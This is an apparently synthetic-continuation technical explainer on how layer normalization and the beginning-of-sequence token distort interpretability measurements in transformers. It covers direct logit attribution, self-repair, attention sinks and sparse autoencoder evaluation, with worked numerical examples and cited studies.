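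The harm from ignoring normalization depends on what a researcher is measuring. Direct logit attribution is off by about half the true effect on average across the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. It also misses most of what certain neurons do. Researchers had also blamed normalization for the failures of another method, but those failures remained without normalization.

### What folds into the weights

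Suppose a layer multiplies the normalized stream by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. Substituting the LayerNorm formula gives

$$W\left(\gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta\right) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,W'x + b',$$

$$W' = W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right), \qquad b' = W\beta + b.$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ is the matrix with $\gamma$ on its diagonal, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and the bracket subtracts the mean. Both $W'$ and $b'$ depend only on trained weights, so a researcher can compute them once and use them for every text. This is called folding, and it is exact. TransformerLens, an interpretability software library, has a function for it. After folding, the only step left in LayerNorm or RMSNorm is dividing by one number.

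The division by $\sigma(x)$ can't be folded into the weights, so researchers usually freeze $\sigma(x)$ instead. They use "freeze" for two different practices. In direct logit attribution, it means keeping the value that $\sigma$ had at the same position in the recorded run. This reproduces the run exactly and causes errors only when the researcher uses it to predict what would happen if something changed.

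The other practice replaces $\sigma$ with an average over many positions and texts. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, reports that making this replacement everywhere in GPT-2 Small at once broke the model beyond repair. Its loss stayed far above 20 or became NaN. The normal loss is about 3, and guessing every token with equal probability would give about 10.8.

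### Changing a logit without writing to it

A residual stream with two entries shows how a recorded scale can mislead. Suppose normalization only divides the vector by its length, and the logit of interest is the second entry of the result. The final stream is (3, 4), and the component being tested wrote (3, 0).

The length of (3, 4) is 5, so the logit is 4/5, or 0.8. Direct logit attribution divides the component's output by the same 5, which gives (0.6, 0), so the component's credit is 0. But without the component, the stream would be (0, 4), with a length of 4 and a logit of 4/4, or 1. The component's true effect is therefore 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, because it made the stream longer.

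In general, let $r$ be the final stream, $c$ the component's output and $w$ the folded output weights for one token. The direct effect is the change in the logit when $c$ is present in the final stream rather than absent, with the scale computed afresh each time and all other components' outputs unchanged:

$$\text{DE} = \frac{w\cdot r}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{w\cdot(r-c)}{\sigma(r-c)}.$$

Direct logit attribution gives $w\cdot c/\sigma(r)$ instead. Subtracting one from the other leaves

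$$\text{DE} - \text{DLA} = w\cdot(r-c)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(r-c)}\right),$$

which in the example is 4 × (1/5 − 1/4) = −0.2. The first factor comes from everything the other components wrote. If they support a token strongly, even a slight change in the scale can shift its logit by more than the component's own contribution.

### Neurons that control confidence

A component that only lengthens the stream multiplies every logit by the same factor. Suppose two tokens would have logits of 5 and 2 without the component, giving the first a probability of 95%. If the component multiplies both logits by 0.8, they become 4 and 1.6, and the probability falls to 92%. The component can therefore change the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking.

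Some neurons in the last MLP layer work almost entirely in this way. They puzzled researchers because their output weights are unusually large but have little effect on the logits through the output matrix. Training usually penalizes large weights (weight decay), so weights that stay large are probably useful. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains what these neurons do and calls them entropy neurons. Others call them confidence neurons.

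Researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They ran this test twice for each neuron, first letting the final LayerNorm scale respond and then holding it at its original value. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six confidence neurons. For some of these six, only a small part of the effect remained when the scale was fixed.

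GPT-2 Small's output matrix turns the 768 numbers in the stream into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues found that roughly the last dozen of the matrix's 768 singular directions have almost no effect on the logits, although a matrix of this shape could let every direction affect the prediction. The confidence neurons write almost exclusively in these dozen directions, which correspond to the first entry in the example above, so direct logit attribution assigns them almost no effect.

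The researchers found such neurons in models from several other families, including Llama 2 7B. There, ablating them changed how spread out the predictions were but rarely changed the top prediction. In repeated text, where induction heads make a model very confident, the neurons reduced that confidence, which limits the loss when the repetition ends. Neurons that lower confidence increased the loss when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong, as hedging should.

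Besides the final scale, Stolfo and colleagues describe another control on confidence, "token frequency neurons", which move the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of words.

### Why ablated models seem to repair themselves

Ablation lets the scale respond, which causes a different confusion. The logit of the correct token often falls by less than the ablated head had contributed to it, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it as

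$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

The last term is the change in the head's own contribution at the original scale. If a head contributed 0.5 to the logit and ablating the head lowers it by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda had expected attention heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all of this. But they also found self-repair after ablating heads in the last layer of Pythia models. In these models the attention heads and MLP layer at the same depth run in parallel, so nothing follows a last-layer head except the final normalization. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after ablation, the logit changes by

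$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5, and ablating it shrinks the scale so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale makes up for 38% of the lost contribution, even though no other component changed its output.

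Ablating a head usually shrinks the scale because the head's output tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, especially when the head and other components all support the correct token. Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M made its largest contributions. Resample ablation shrank the scale on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99%, and zero ablation on all of them. For another head in that layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had supported that token.

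It is hard to measure how much of a head's effect normalization restores. Rushing and Nanda report an average of about 30% of the direct effect across many layers, but they limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100% because the raw percentages were extreme. They advise treating the average as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate. In an appendix, they add that the average could partly reflect normalization restoring more than the head's whole direct effect in 30% of cases.

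The paper also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is different from a share of the direct effect. In the example with a logit of 10, normalization restores 38% of the direct effect but accounts for all of the self-repair. In real models, normalization accounts for only part of the self-repair. Some of the rest comes from neurons that normally erase part of a head's output and erase less of it once the head is ablated.

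The part of self-repair due to normalization appears to be a side effect of ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream, though Rushing and Nanda had at first assumed that self-repair was intentional. They recommend either freezing the normalization scale while ablating or avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the length most.

That advice suits tests of whether later heads take over from an ablated one, but it would be wrong for studying confidence neurons, because freezing the scale removes their effect.

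### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

These experiments don't show how large the error of direct logit attribution is for ordinary heads. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured it as part of work on removing LayerNorm from the GPT-2 models.

They extended Heimersheim's method, which removes one normalization at a time and trains the model further in between. They removed each one by fixing $\sigma(x)$ at its average at that moment. They started with the normalizations before the MLP layers, from the first layer to the last, and then removed those for queries and keys, those for values, and the one before the output matrix. In GPT-2 Small, they made 37 removals between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run, with about 524,000 tokens per step.

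The loss usually jumped after a removal and then recovered. To keep training stable, Baroni and colleagues added a penalty that pushed $\sigma$ towards the same value at every position. Some runs still failed, most often while they were removing the value normalizations.

Each model without LayerNorm had a control that received the same amount of further training with LayerNorm intact. The table gives each version's loss on OpenWebText, the dataset used for the further training.

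| Model | Original | Further training, LayerNorm kept | Further training, LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.10 | 3.01 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.66 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.51 |

Removing normalization increases the loss by the difference between the last two columns, which is between 0.01 and 0.07. Training for longer did not reduce this difference. Heimersheim estimated that GPT-2 Small's loss would rise by roughly 0.05 if it had 93 million parameters instead of 117 million. An increase of that size is small for a researcher who wants a model that is easier to analyse, though it would matter to a company selling a model.

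The exception was GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm on The Pile, a more varied dataset. Its average loss was 130, although its median loss was close to the original's (1.09 compared with 1.01). Three of the 10,000 samples caused the high average. They contained tokens or combinations of tokens missing from the further training, and the loss on a single token reached 5 million. Normalization limits how extreme a logit can be by keeping the vector that enters the output matrix at a nearly constant length, but dividing by a fixed number does not.

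Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. Their results show that GPT-2 can learn to work without LayerNorm, but not what the original models use it for. Heimersheim had argued from the same kind of evidence that freezing the scale "probably does not obscure important model behaviour", while noting that the original model doesn't work at all with averaged scales. Measurements of direct logit attribution are less reassuring.

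Baroni and colleagues computed the direct effect of every head in GPT-2 Small on the correct token's logit, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, and compared it with direct logit attribution. The average size of the error was 49% of the average size of the effect in the original model (95% confidence interval 30 to 66%), 58% in the control, and 0% in the model without LayerNorm. The error must be zero in the model without LayerNorm because direct effect and direct logit attribution are identical when the divisor is constant.

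Three things affect how worrying the 49% is. The direct effect here compares the final stream with the same stream minus the head's entire output, as in zero ablation, so the change in length may be unusually large. The measure also uses only one logit, so it may include shifts common to all logits, which don't change the probabilities. Finally, researchers often use direct logit attribution only to find the most important heads, and an error of this size might not change their ranking.

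The random neurons that Stolfo and colleagues tested showed no such discrepancy. This may be because a single neuron usually adds much less to the residual stream than an attention head does, and because they replaced each neuron's activation with its average instead of zero.

### What changed inside the models

Removing LayerNorm also confirmed how confidence neurons work. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three neurons in each version of GPT-2 Medium and replaced their activations with averages. This changed the loss in the original model, changed it less in the control, and didn't change it in the model without LayerNorm.

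That model was also overconfident. The average entropy (uncertainty) of its predictions was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. The typical gap between its confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues thought that losing the confidence neurons probably didn't fully explain the overconfidence, because the other layers also had to process input vectors of more varied length.

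Removing LayerNorm also changed the vector at the first position. In the versions of GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the length of this vector jumped from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, far above the length at other positions. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout. The penalty on uneven scales encouraged this, but the same change appeared in runs without the penalty. A fixed divisor can't compensate for an unusually long vector, so the model seems to have learned not to produce one.

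Researchers had identified an unusually long vector at the first position as a key part of the mechanism behind attention sinks. But without it, the share of heads in which the first token received at least 30% of the attention fell only from 55% to 45%, so most of these sinks don't need it.

Baroni and colleagues released the models for other researchers to study. They warned that the models' internals resemble those of the original GPT-2 models but don't match them exactly, so a finding about one set of models may not hold for the other.

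### A failure that normalization did not cause

The same experiment found that LayerNorm did not cause the errors of attribution patching, a shortcut for activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on a "corrupted" prompt, inserts one activation recorded on a "clean" prompt, and measures how far the output moves towards the clean answer. For indirect object identification, the corrupted prompt might have Mary instead of John give the bag, so the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". Each activation tested needs a separate run.

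Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation, at the rate given by the gradient on the corrupted prompt:

$$\Delta f \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

Attribution patching takes two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimated that this would make testing every head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt about 30,000 times faster. Nanda found the method's estimates decent for small pieces such as a head's output, but bad for the whole residual stream.

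Normalization was a plausible cause, and Nanda called it "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". Suppose again that normalization divides by length, and that the output is the first entry of the result. The stream is (1, 0) on the corrupted prompt and (0, 1) on the clean one, so patching changes the output from 1 to 0. But the gradient at (1, 0) is zero, because lengthening the vector doesn't change the normalized result, and a tiny step sideways turns the vector but barely changes its first entry. Attribution patching would therefore estimate the effect as zero.

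If such cases were the main problem, removing LayerNorm should have made attribution patching's estimates much more accurate. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 indirect object identification prompts, using the original GPT-2 Small, the control, and the model without LayerNorm. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to be inaccurate, and compared the estimates with the results of activation patching.

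The three models gave very similar results. Averaged over layers, the improvement from removing LayerNorm was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082), so the estimates were no better and perhaps slightly worse. Baroni and colleagues had expected an improvement, and concluded that the errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the model. The remaining candidates are the attention softmax and the MLP layers.

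The test covered only one task in one small model, and the further training may have changed how the other nonlinear parts behave. Still, the test removed the suspected cause where its effect should have been easiest to see. A researcher who switched to a model without LayerNorm would get exact direct logit attribution but could not expect better attribution patching.

*AtP*, by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), had already identified two kinds of failure that make attribution patching overlook components that matter, and changed the method to address both. Nanda considered missing a component the most harmful kind of error for a method meant to narrow a search, because a later check can correct a false lead but won't recover a component that nobody followed up.

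### Features that normalization can restore

Normalization can also make a component look inactive when a researcher examines its activity before the rescaling. The authors of *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave this warning about their own invention. They wanted MLP neurons that each respond to one recognizable thing, and replaced the usual activation function with

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x).$$

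SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, preserves features concentrated in one neuron and suppresses features spread over many. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (1, −1, 1, −1) into about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), a much shorter vector. With SoLU, the share of neurons for which people could quickly find a clear interpretation rose from 35% to 60%, although the gain was smaller in the largest model.

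On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm directly after it fixed this. The researchers had hoped the extra LayerNorm would help with training, but came to believe that part of the benefit had another source. LayerNorm ignores the overall size of its input, so it undoes some of the suppression. In the example, the second vector is only about a sixth as long as the first after SoLU, but LayerNorm gives both a length of 2. The denominator of the softmax cancels completely:

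$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \odot \exp(x)).$$

Anthropic's researchers worried that features spread over many neurons were being "smuggled through" as small activations, which the LayerNorm then enlarged. They interpreted the activations before this LayerNorm, where such features are easy to overlook. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, an online discussion of the paper, warns that anyone who looks only at those activations could falsely believe they understood every feature.

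They found some empirical as well as theoretical support for this, but still considered SoLU a net gain because it let them understand more neurons than before. They later wrote that their paper on toy models of superposition had superseded their explanation of why features spread over several neurons. In 2023 Anthropic researchers instead kept an ordinary activation function and trained a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to split an MLP layer's activity into more features than the layer has neurons.

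### Information that shares one scale

The scale also affects what attention heads can read. Interpretability researchers often describe a head as using only one kind of information, such as position, and ignoring everything else in the stream. A previous-token head is the standard example. If $x$ is a sum of parts, one for each kind of information, a matrix $P$ can pick out the part for position. But normalization comes first, so the head receives

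$$P\,\frac{x}{|x|} = \frac{x_{\text{position}}}{|x_{\text{position}} + x_{\text{token}} + \cdots|}.$$

Normalization divides the position part of a vector by the length of the whole vector, so the result also depends on the token. Suppose the position part has length 3 and is at right angles to the part for the token's identity. If the token part has length 4, the position part has length 0.6 after normalization. If the token part has length 1, the position part has length 0.95. A key that depends on position alone would then give a 58% higher score in the second case, only because the token is different.

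*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) proves that a head can read one part without interference from the others only if each part has a constant length and the parts are at right angles to one another. Without normalization, the parts would only need to be linearly independent, so that some matrix could separate them.

The interference can change which token a head mainly attends to when its top two scores are close. Suppose they are 10 and 9.5. If interference lowers the first by 3% and raises the second by 3%, they become about 9.7 and 9.8, and a head with sharp enough attention will attend mainly to the wrong token. Menary and colleagues call this "circuit collapse". If the top score is 10 and every other score is at most 5, shifts of a few percent will hardly change the head's attention. Interference in the query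 alone can't cause circuit collapse, because it multiplies all the scores by the same factor.

To estimate how much this might matter, Menary and colleagues trained small transformers to do addition. Excluding the token that begins each sequence, 90% of the vectors that heads attended to in the standard design had lengths within about 20% of the median. They then added random noise to the lengths of queries, keys and values. Among heads that concentrated on one token, 1% switched to a different token when the noise reached 11%. In two variations of the model, the same share switched at 7.5% and 5.5%.

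Applying 1% noise to all layers at once reduced accuracy by about 10% or more, mostly through heads that spread their attention over several tokens. These figures measure sensitivity to artificial noise. Menary and colleagues did not observe real interference between kinds of information, and they expected a fully trained model to have learned to manage it on familiar inputs.

Normalizing the queries, keys and values instead of the stream removes the strict conditions. A model built this way did about as well as the standard design on familiar problems, with 91.0% of tokens correct compared with 91.4%. On the hardest unfamiliar problems it got only 46.8% right, compared with 66.7% for the standard design, so avoiding the interference did not make the model more reliable.

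## Leaving out the beginning-of-sequence token

Menary and colleagues excluded the token that begins each sequence when they reported that the vectors in their addition models had similar lengths. Many researchers do the same, because the vector at the first position in a trained transformer is often many times longer than the rest and nearly the same for every text, and most heads give that position most of their attention. The equations in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" treat that position as one more term in each sum.

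A reader who trusts those equations may take heavy attention to the first token as evidence that the token matters, or compute an average that mostly reflects a single position. The best-documented errors come from running a model without a beginning-of-sequence token, which can ruin its predictions or replace a word's vector with one that contains almost no information about the word. Excluding the first token from autoencoder training is mostly a precaution. One puzzling result about autoencoders had a different cause.

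### How the first position becomes different

The causal mask hides later positions, so the first position has to give itself an attention weight of 1 in every head, while later positions average over several tokens. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced how Llama models use this difference within their first two layers. They call the mechanism the P0-Sink Circuit, where P0 is the first position, counting from zero.

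It starts with the first attention layer. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. Peng and colleagues modelled the values as vectors of length 1, with an expected dot product of $\alpha^2$ between any two of them. If a head gives them weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of its output $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2.$$

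At the first position the sum is 1, so the squared length is also 1. If $\alpha^2$ is 0.25 and a later position spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, the sum is 0.1 and the output's length is about 0.57. In Llama 3.1 8B, run without a BOS token, the first attention layer's output had an average length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th. The output at the first position also keeps a more consistent direction, because nothing else mixes into it.

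The MLP layers then amplify this signal. After two layers, the first position's vector is very long and points in almost the same direction whatever the first token was. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how an MLP layer can do this. In many recent models, the MLP multiplies two functions of its input, so its output grows with the square of the input along certain directions. The resulting vector has a few enormous entries, which researchers call massive activations.

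Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment that supports their emphasis on the causal mask. When researchers stopped a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it, that token became an attention sink. Merely lengthening a token's vector did not have this effect.

Normalization turns the long vector into a nearly constant one. Suppose one of 768 entries is 3,000 and the others are around 1. RMSNorm divides them all by about 108, so the large entry becomes 27.7 and the others about 0.009. Almost no information about the original token remains, so the key is nearly the same for every prompt, and heads can learn queries that match it.

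A token with a short key can still get high attention scores. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that in Llama 3 8B the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its residual stream vector is much longer. The first token gets high scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries. For example, with a query of length 1, a key of length 2 whose cosine with the query is 0.9 scores 1.8, while a key of length 10 whose cosine is 0.05 scores 0.5.

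### Whether the long vector causes the sink

The long vector and the heavy attention often appear together. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that both jump at around layer 2 in Llama 2 7B, and interprets the long vector as a critical precursor to the heavy attention. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that massive activations, rather than the softmax, cause sinks.

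Other experiments weakened or removed massive activations without eliminating attention sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a modification that weakens the gradients passing through the values during training, which suppressed massive activations but left the sinks. Most of GPT-2 Medium's sinks also survived when Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm, although the first vector was no longer unusually long. The softmax does matter, since Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention, in which the weights don't have to sum to one. A very long vector is therefore probably just one convenient way to give the first position a recognizable key.

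### How much attention the first position gets

Researchers usually measure sinks by counting heads. For a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads and a text of $T$ tokens, the sink rate is

$$\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} A^{\ell,h}_{i1} > \epsilon\right],$$

the share of heads that give the first position an average weight above a threshold $\epsilon$. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, used a demanding threshold of 0.8 on 170 prompts. By that standard, 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B were sinks, 73% in the 70B model and 78% of the 16,128 heads in the 405B model.

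The paper's introduction says that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the 405B model's attention goes to the BOS token, but the 78% in the table is the share of heads that give the token more than 0.8 of their attention. That puts the token's share of all attention between about 63% and 96%, so almost 80% is plausible.

### Being first and being BOS

Omitting the BOS token usually moves the attention sink to the first remaining token. In "Mary lent John a book, so John thanked", that token is "Mary", which is also the answer. Heads that have no role in this prompt may attend to "Mary" by default, and a researcher reading the attention patterns could mistake them for heads that retrieve the name. The early layers may also overwrite much of the information about Mary in that token's vector.

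How much the sink depends on the BOS token itself varies with training. The table combines measurements by Peng and colleagues on released models with those by Barbero and colleagues on models of about 120 million parameters, both with a threshold of 0.3. (The losses come from different texts, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.)

| Model | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
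|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 3.22 | 3.32 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 2.44 | 2.39 |
| Small model, trained with only end-of-text markers | 65.1% | 65.2% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| Small model, trained with BOS before each document | 83.3% | 50.2% | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Small model, trained with BOS always in first position | 90.8% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |

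In the Llama models, removing the BOS token mainly affects the first two layers. From the third layer on, the sink rate of Llama 3.1 8B is 95.4% with or without the BOS token, because by then the model has turned whatever token comes first into a sink.

The small model that always saw the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token first in training never learned to work without it. When the token is left out, the model's loss rises from 2.69 to 7.56, roughly the difference between choosing among 15 equally likely tokens and 1,900. Anyone who ran such a model without BOS to interpret it would be studying a broken model.

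Mistral also loses its sink, but its predictions get slightly better. Peng and colleagues attribute the loss of the sink to sliding-window attention, in which each position can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. The first token soon falls outside that window, so they think training did not favor a sink based on position. They inferred this from comparing model families and left a detailed investigation for later. A missing sink may also do more harm in longer texts. Theirs were at most 64 tokens long, while Barbero and colleagues used texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens.

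Repetition can remove a sink even when the first token is present. Gu and colleagues found that sinks disappear in Llama and Mistral models when the input is just the first token repeated. The average of identical values equals each of them, so the attention output vector is no shorter at later positions than at the first. Rotary encoding doesn't change this because it affects only queries and keys, not values. The early layers therefore can't distinguish the first position from the others.

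Sinks can also form at other tokens that carry little meaning. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) traced every token in "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and found massive activations mainly at "Summer" and the first period. Discarding the first position can therefore leave some extreme vectors in place.

### High attention, little effect

The most natural mistake to make with the teaching model is to read attention weights as importance. A head that puts 0.8 of its attention on BOS usually gets less than 80% of its information there, because its output also depends on the value vectors, and the one at BOS is usually small.

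Value-weighted attention corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the vector that the head would write if it attended only to that position:

$$A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j\rVert.$$

Suppose a head at "thanked" has the following weights.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of $W_O v_j$ | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 10% |
| "Mary" | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 75% |
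| All others | 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.12 | 15% |

By attention weight, BOS matters more than five times as much as "Mary", but most of what the head writes comes from "Mary".

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS). In the example they plotted, the value vector at BOS was the shortest and the one at the apostrophe was the longest. The head therefore writes a lot after an apostrophe and very little the rest of the time. Averaging its attention over ordinary text would suggest that the head is devoted to BOS, even though its function involves apostrophes.

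Value-weighted attention ignores direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other both look important, as does a long vector that no later layer uses. To find out what a position contributes to a particular logit, a researcher can apply direct logit attribution to each term $A_{ij} W_O v_j$, subject to the errors already described for that method.

The weight on BOS is still informative because it controls how strongly the head acts. If BOS were removed from the example and the other tokens kept their proportions, the weight on "Mary" would rise from 0.15 to 0.75, and its contribution from 0.6 to 3. For the same reason, hiding the BOS column of an attention pattern and rescaling the rest to sum to one is misleading. A head that gives BOS a weight of 0.99 and "John" 0.008 is almost inactive, but after rescaling it would appear to give "John" a weight of 0.8.

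### Averages that describe one position

A single long vector can dominate any statistic based on squared lengths. If the first vector is $r$ times as long as each of the other $n-1$ vectors, its share of the total squared length is

$$\frac{r^2}{r^2 + n - 1}.$$

With $r = 10$, the share is 100/611, or about 16%, in a text of 512 tokens and 44% in a text of 128. With $r = 60$ and 512 tokens, it is 88%. The first vector affects plain averages of vectors less. In the last case, it shifts the average by at most 60/512, or about 0.12 of an ordinary vector's length.

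This matters for sparse autoencoders, which encode each activation vector using a small number of active features and then try to rebuild the vector from them. Researchers usually judge them by the squared error. If the first vector holds 88% of the total squared length, an autoencoder that rebuilt it perfectly and output zeros for the other 511 vectors would account for that 88%. A single feature could be enough to rebuild the first vector, because it hardly changes from text to text.

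Scaling the inputs causes a related problem. Developers often divide all the activations by one number so that their mean squared length is 1. With $r = 60$ and 512 tokens, this would shrink the ordinary vectors to a length of about 0.35, so a penalty or threshold suited to vectors of length 1 would not suit them.

Large public collections of autoencoders avoid both problems by leaving the token's activations out of training. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, used no activations from BOS, end-of-sequence or padding tokens. *Llama Scope* (2024) placed a start token before every document so that the model would run normally, but excluded that token's activations from training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also excluded BOS and padding positions when it trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B.

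These precautions show that developers expected trouble from the first position, but not that an earlier autoencoder gave a wrong result because of it. They also create a new risk for users. An autoencoder that wasn't trained on the first vector can't be expected to reconstruct it well, so an average error that includes that position may be a poor measure of the error on ordinary tokens.

Developers also differ in what they exclude. The Qwen Scope developers exclude activations with large norms instead of particular tokens, a rule that would also exclude an extreme vector at a period. They did not specify the threshold, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had to evaluate their autoencoders with cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. Reconstruction scores from different collections of autoencoders may not be comparable if they are calculated over different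 sets of positions.

### A token by itself

In one case, putting a token before the text clearly changed the result. Thomas Dooms and Daniel Wilhelm noticed that autoencoders use much of their capacity to memorize how a model represents individual tokens. They proposed giving the autoencoder this information in a table, with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so that it could use its features to represent context instead.

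Running the model on each token alone to fill the table puts every token in first position, where the early layers replace most of its content with the sink's nearly constant vector. Dooms and Wilhelm got better results when they ran the model on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token followed by the token of interest and recorded the vector at the second position.

A follow-up compared several versions of the table on 50 texts of 1,024 tokens, measuring how closely each version's vectors matched those of the same tokens in real text. In every model, the match was worst when the tokens were run alone. Putting almost anything in front of the token helped, including a randomly chosen word. In Gemma models, the beginning-of-sequence token worked consistently better than the alternatives. The follow-up also trained GPT-2 autoencoders with six versions of the table, and the version with nothing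 before the token gave the highest reconstruction error.

The random-word result shows that most of the error came from the token being first, not from the missing BOS. A researcher who treats the first position as ordinary would have no reason to expect this. In the one-layer teaching model, a token's embedding is the same at every position, so running the token alone would be the cleanest experiment.

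### A puzzle with another cause

In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with either an autoencoder's reconstruction or a random point as far from the original as the reconstruction was. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. This suggested that autoencoders make errors in directions that affect the model unusually strongly, so Gurnee called the errors pathological.

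Gurnee's checks suggest that the first position does not explain the result, even though it can distort averages over many tokens. When Gurnee replaced only the activation at token 32, the reconstruction still changed the prediction for the next token more than twice as much as a random point did. Across all tokens, the whole distribution of effects shifted, so a few extreme cases did not account for the difference. Changing only the length of each vector to match the reconstruction had almost no effect.

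Lee and Heimersheim found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) that the comparison was flawed. A uniformly random direction spreads a disturbance evenly over all 768 dimensions, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Much of the random disturbance therefore falls in directions that have little effect on the model. They instead drew pairs of random vectors from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between the vectors in each pair as the direction.

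With this comparison, the autoencoder's errors no longer looked unusually harmful. In layer 6 they had nearly the same effect as the new random disturbances, though the match was looser in some other layers. The first possible explanation Gurnee had listed was a bad random baseline. The paper also corrected a comparison from Heimersheim's earlier work, in which the random directions had partly subtracted the original activation. Neither correction involved the BOS token.

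### The setting in TransformerLens

Many researchers never decide whether to include a BOS token, because their software has a default setting. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a listing of the interpretability library's code and documentation, explains that the library adds BOS to any text by default, even for models trained without it. If the tokenizer has no BOS token, the library uses the end-of-text token instead.

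The reason given is that heads often use the first position as a resting place and so lose information from the first token. Putting a dummy token there protects the first real word. The documentation says this "empirically seems to give better results" but gives no figures. The measurements above suggest that the benefit varies by model. Adding BOS lowered the loss of Llama 3.1 8B from 2.79 to 2.66, made almost no difference to the small model trained with only end-of-text markers, and slightly raised the loss of Mistral 7B. But an average loss may understate the benefit, because few predictions in a long text depend on the first word.

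The default also causes mistakes in counting tokens. In "Mary lent John a book", "John" is the third token without BOS and the fourth with it. If a researcher finds the position with one setting and runs the model with the other, an experiment meant to change the activation at "John" will instead change the one at "lent" or "a". The documentation warns that this setting is usually the cause of such off-by-one errors. It advises turning the default off when tokenizing only part of a prompt, and not adding BOS to the second half of a prompt if the model has already processed the first half. These warnings suggest that users make such mistakes, but the documentation doesn't report how often, or whether any affected a published result.

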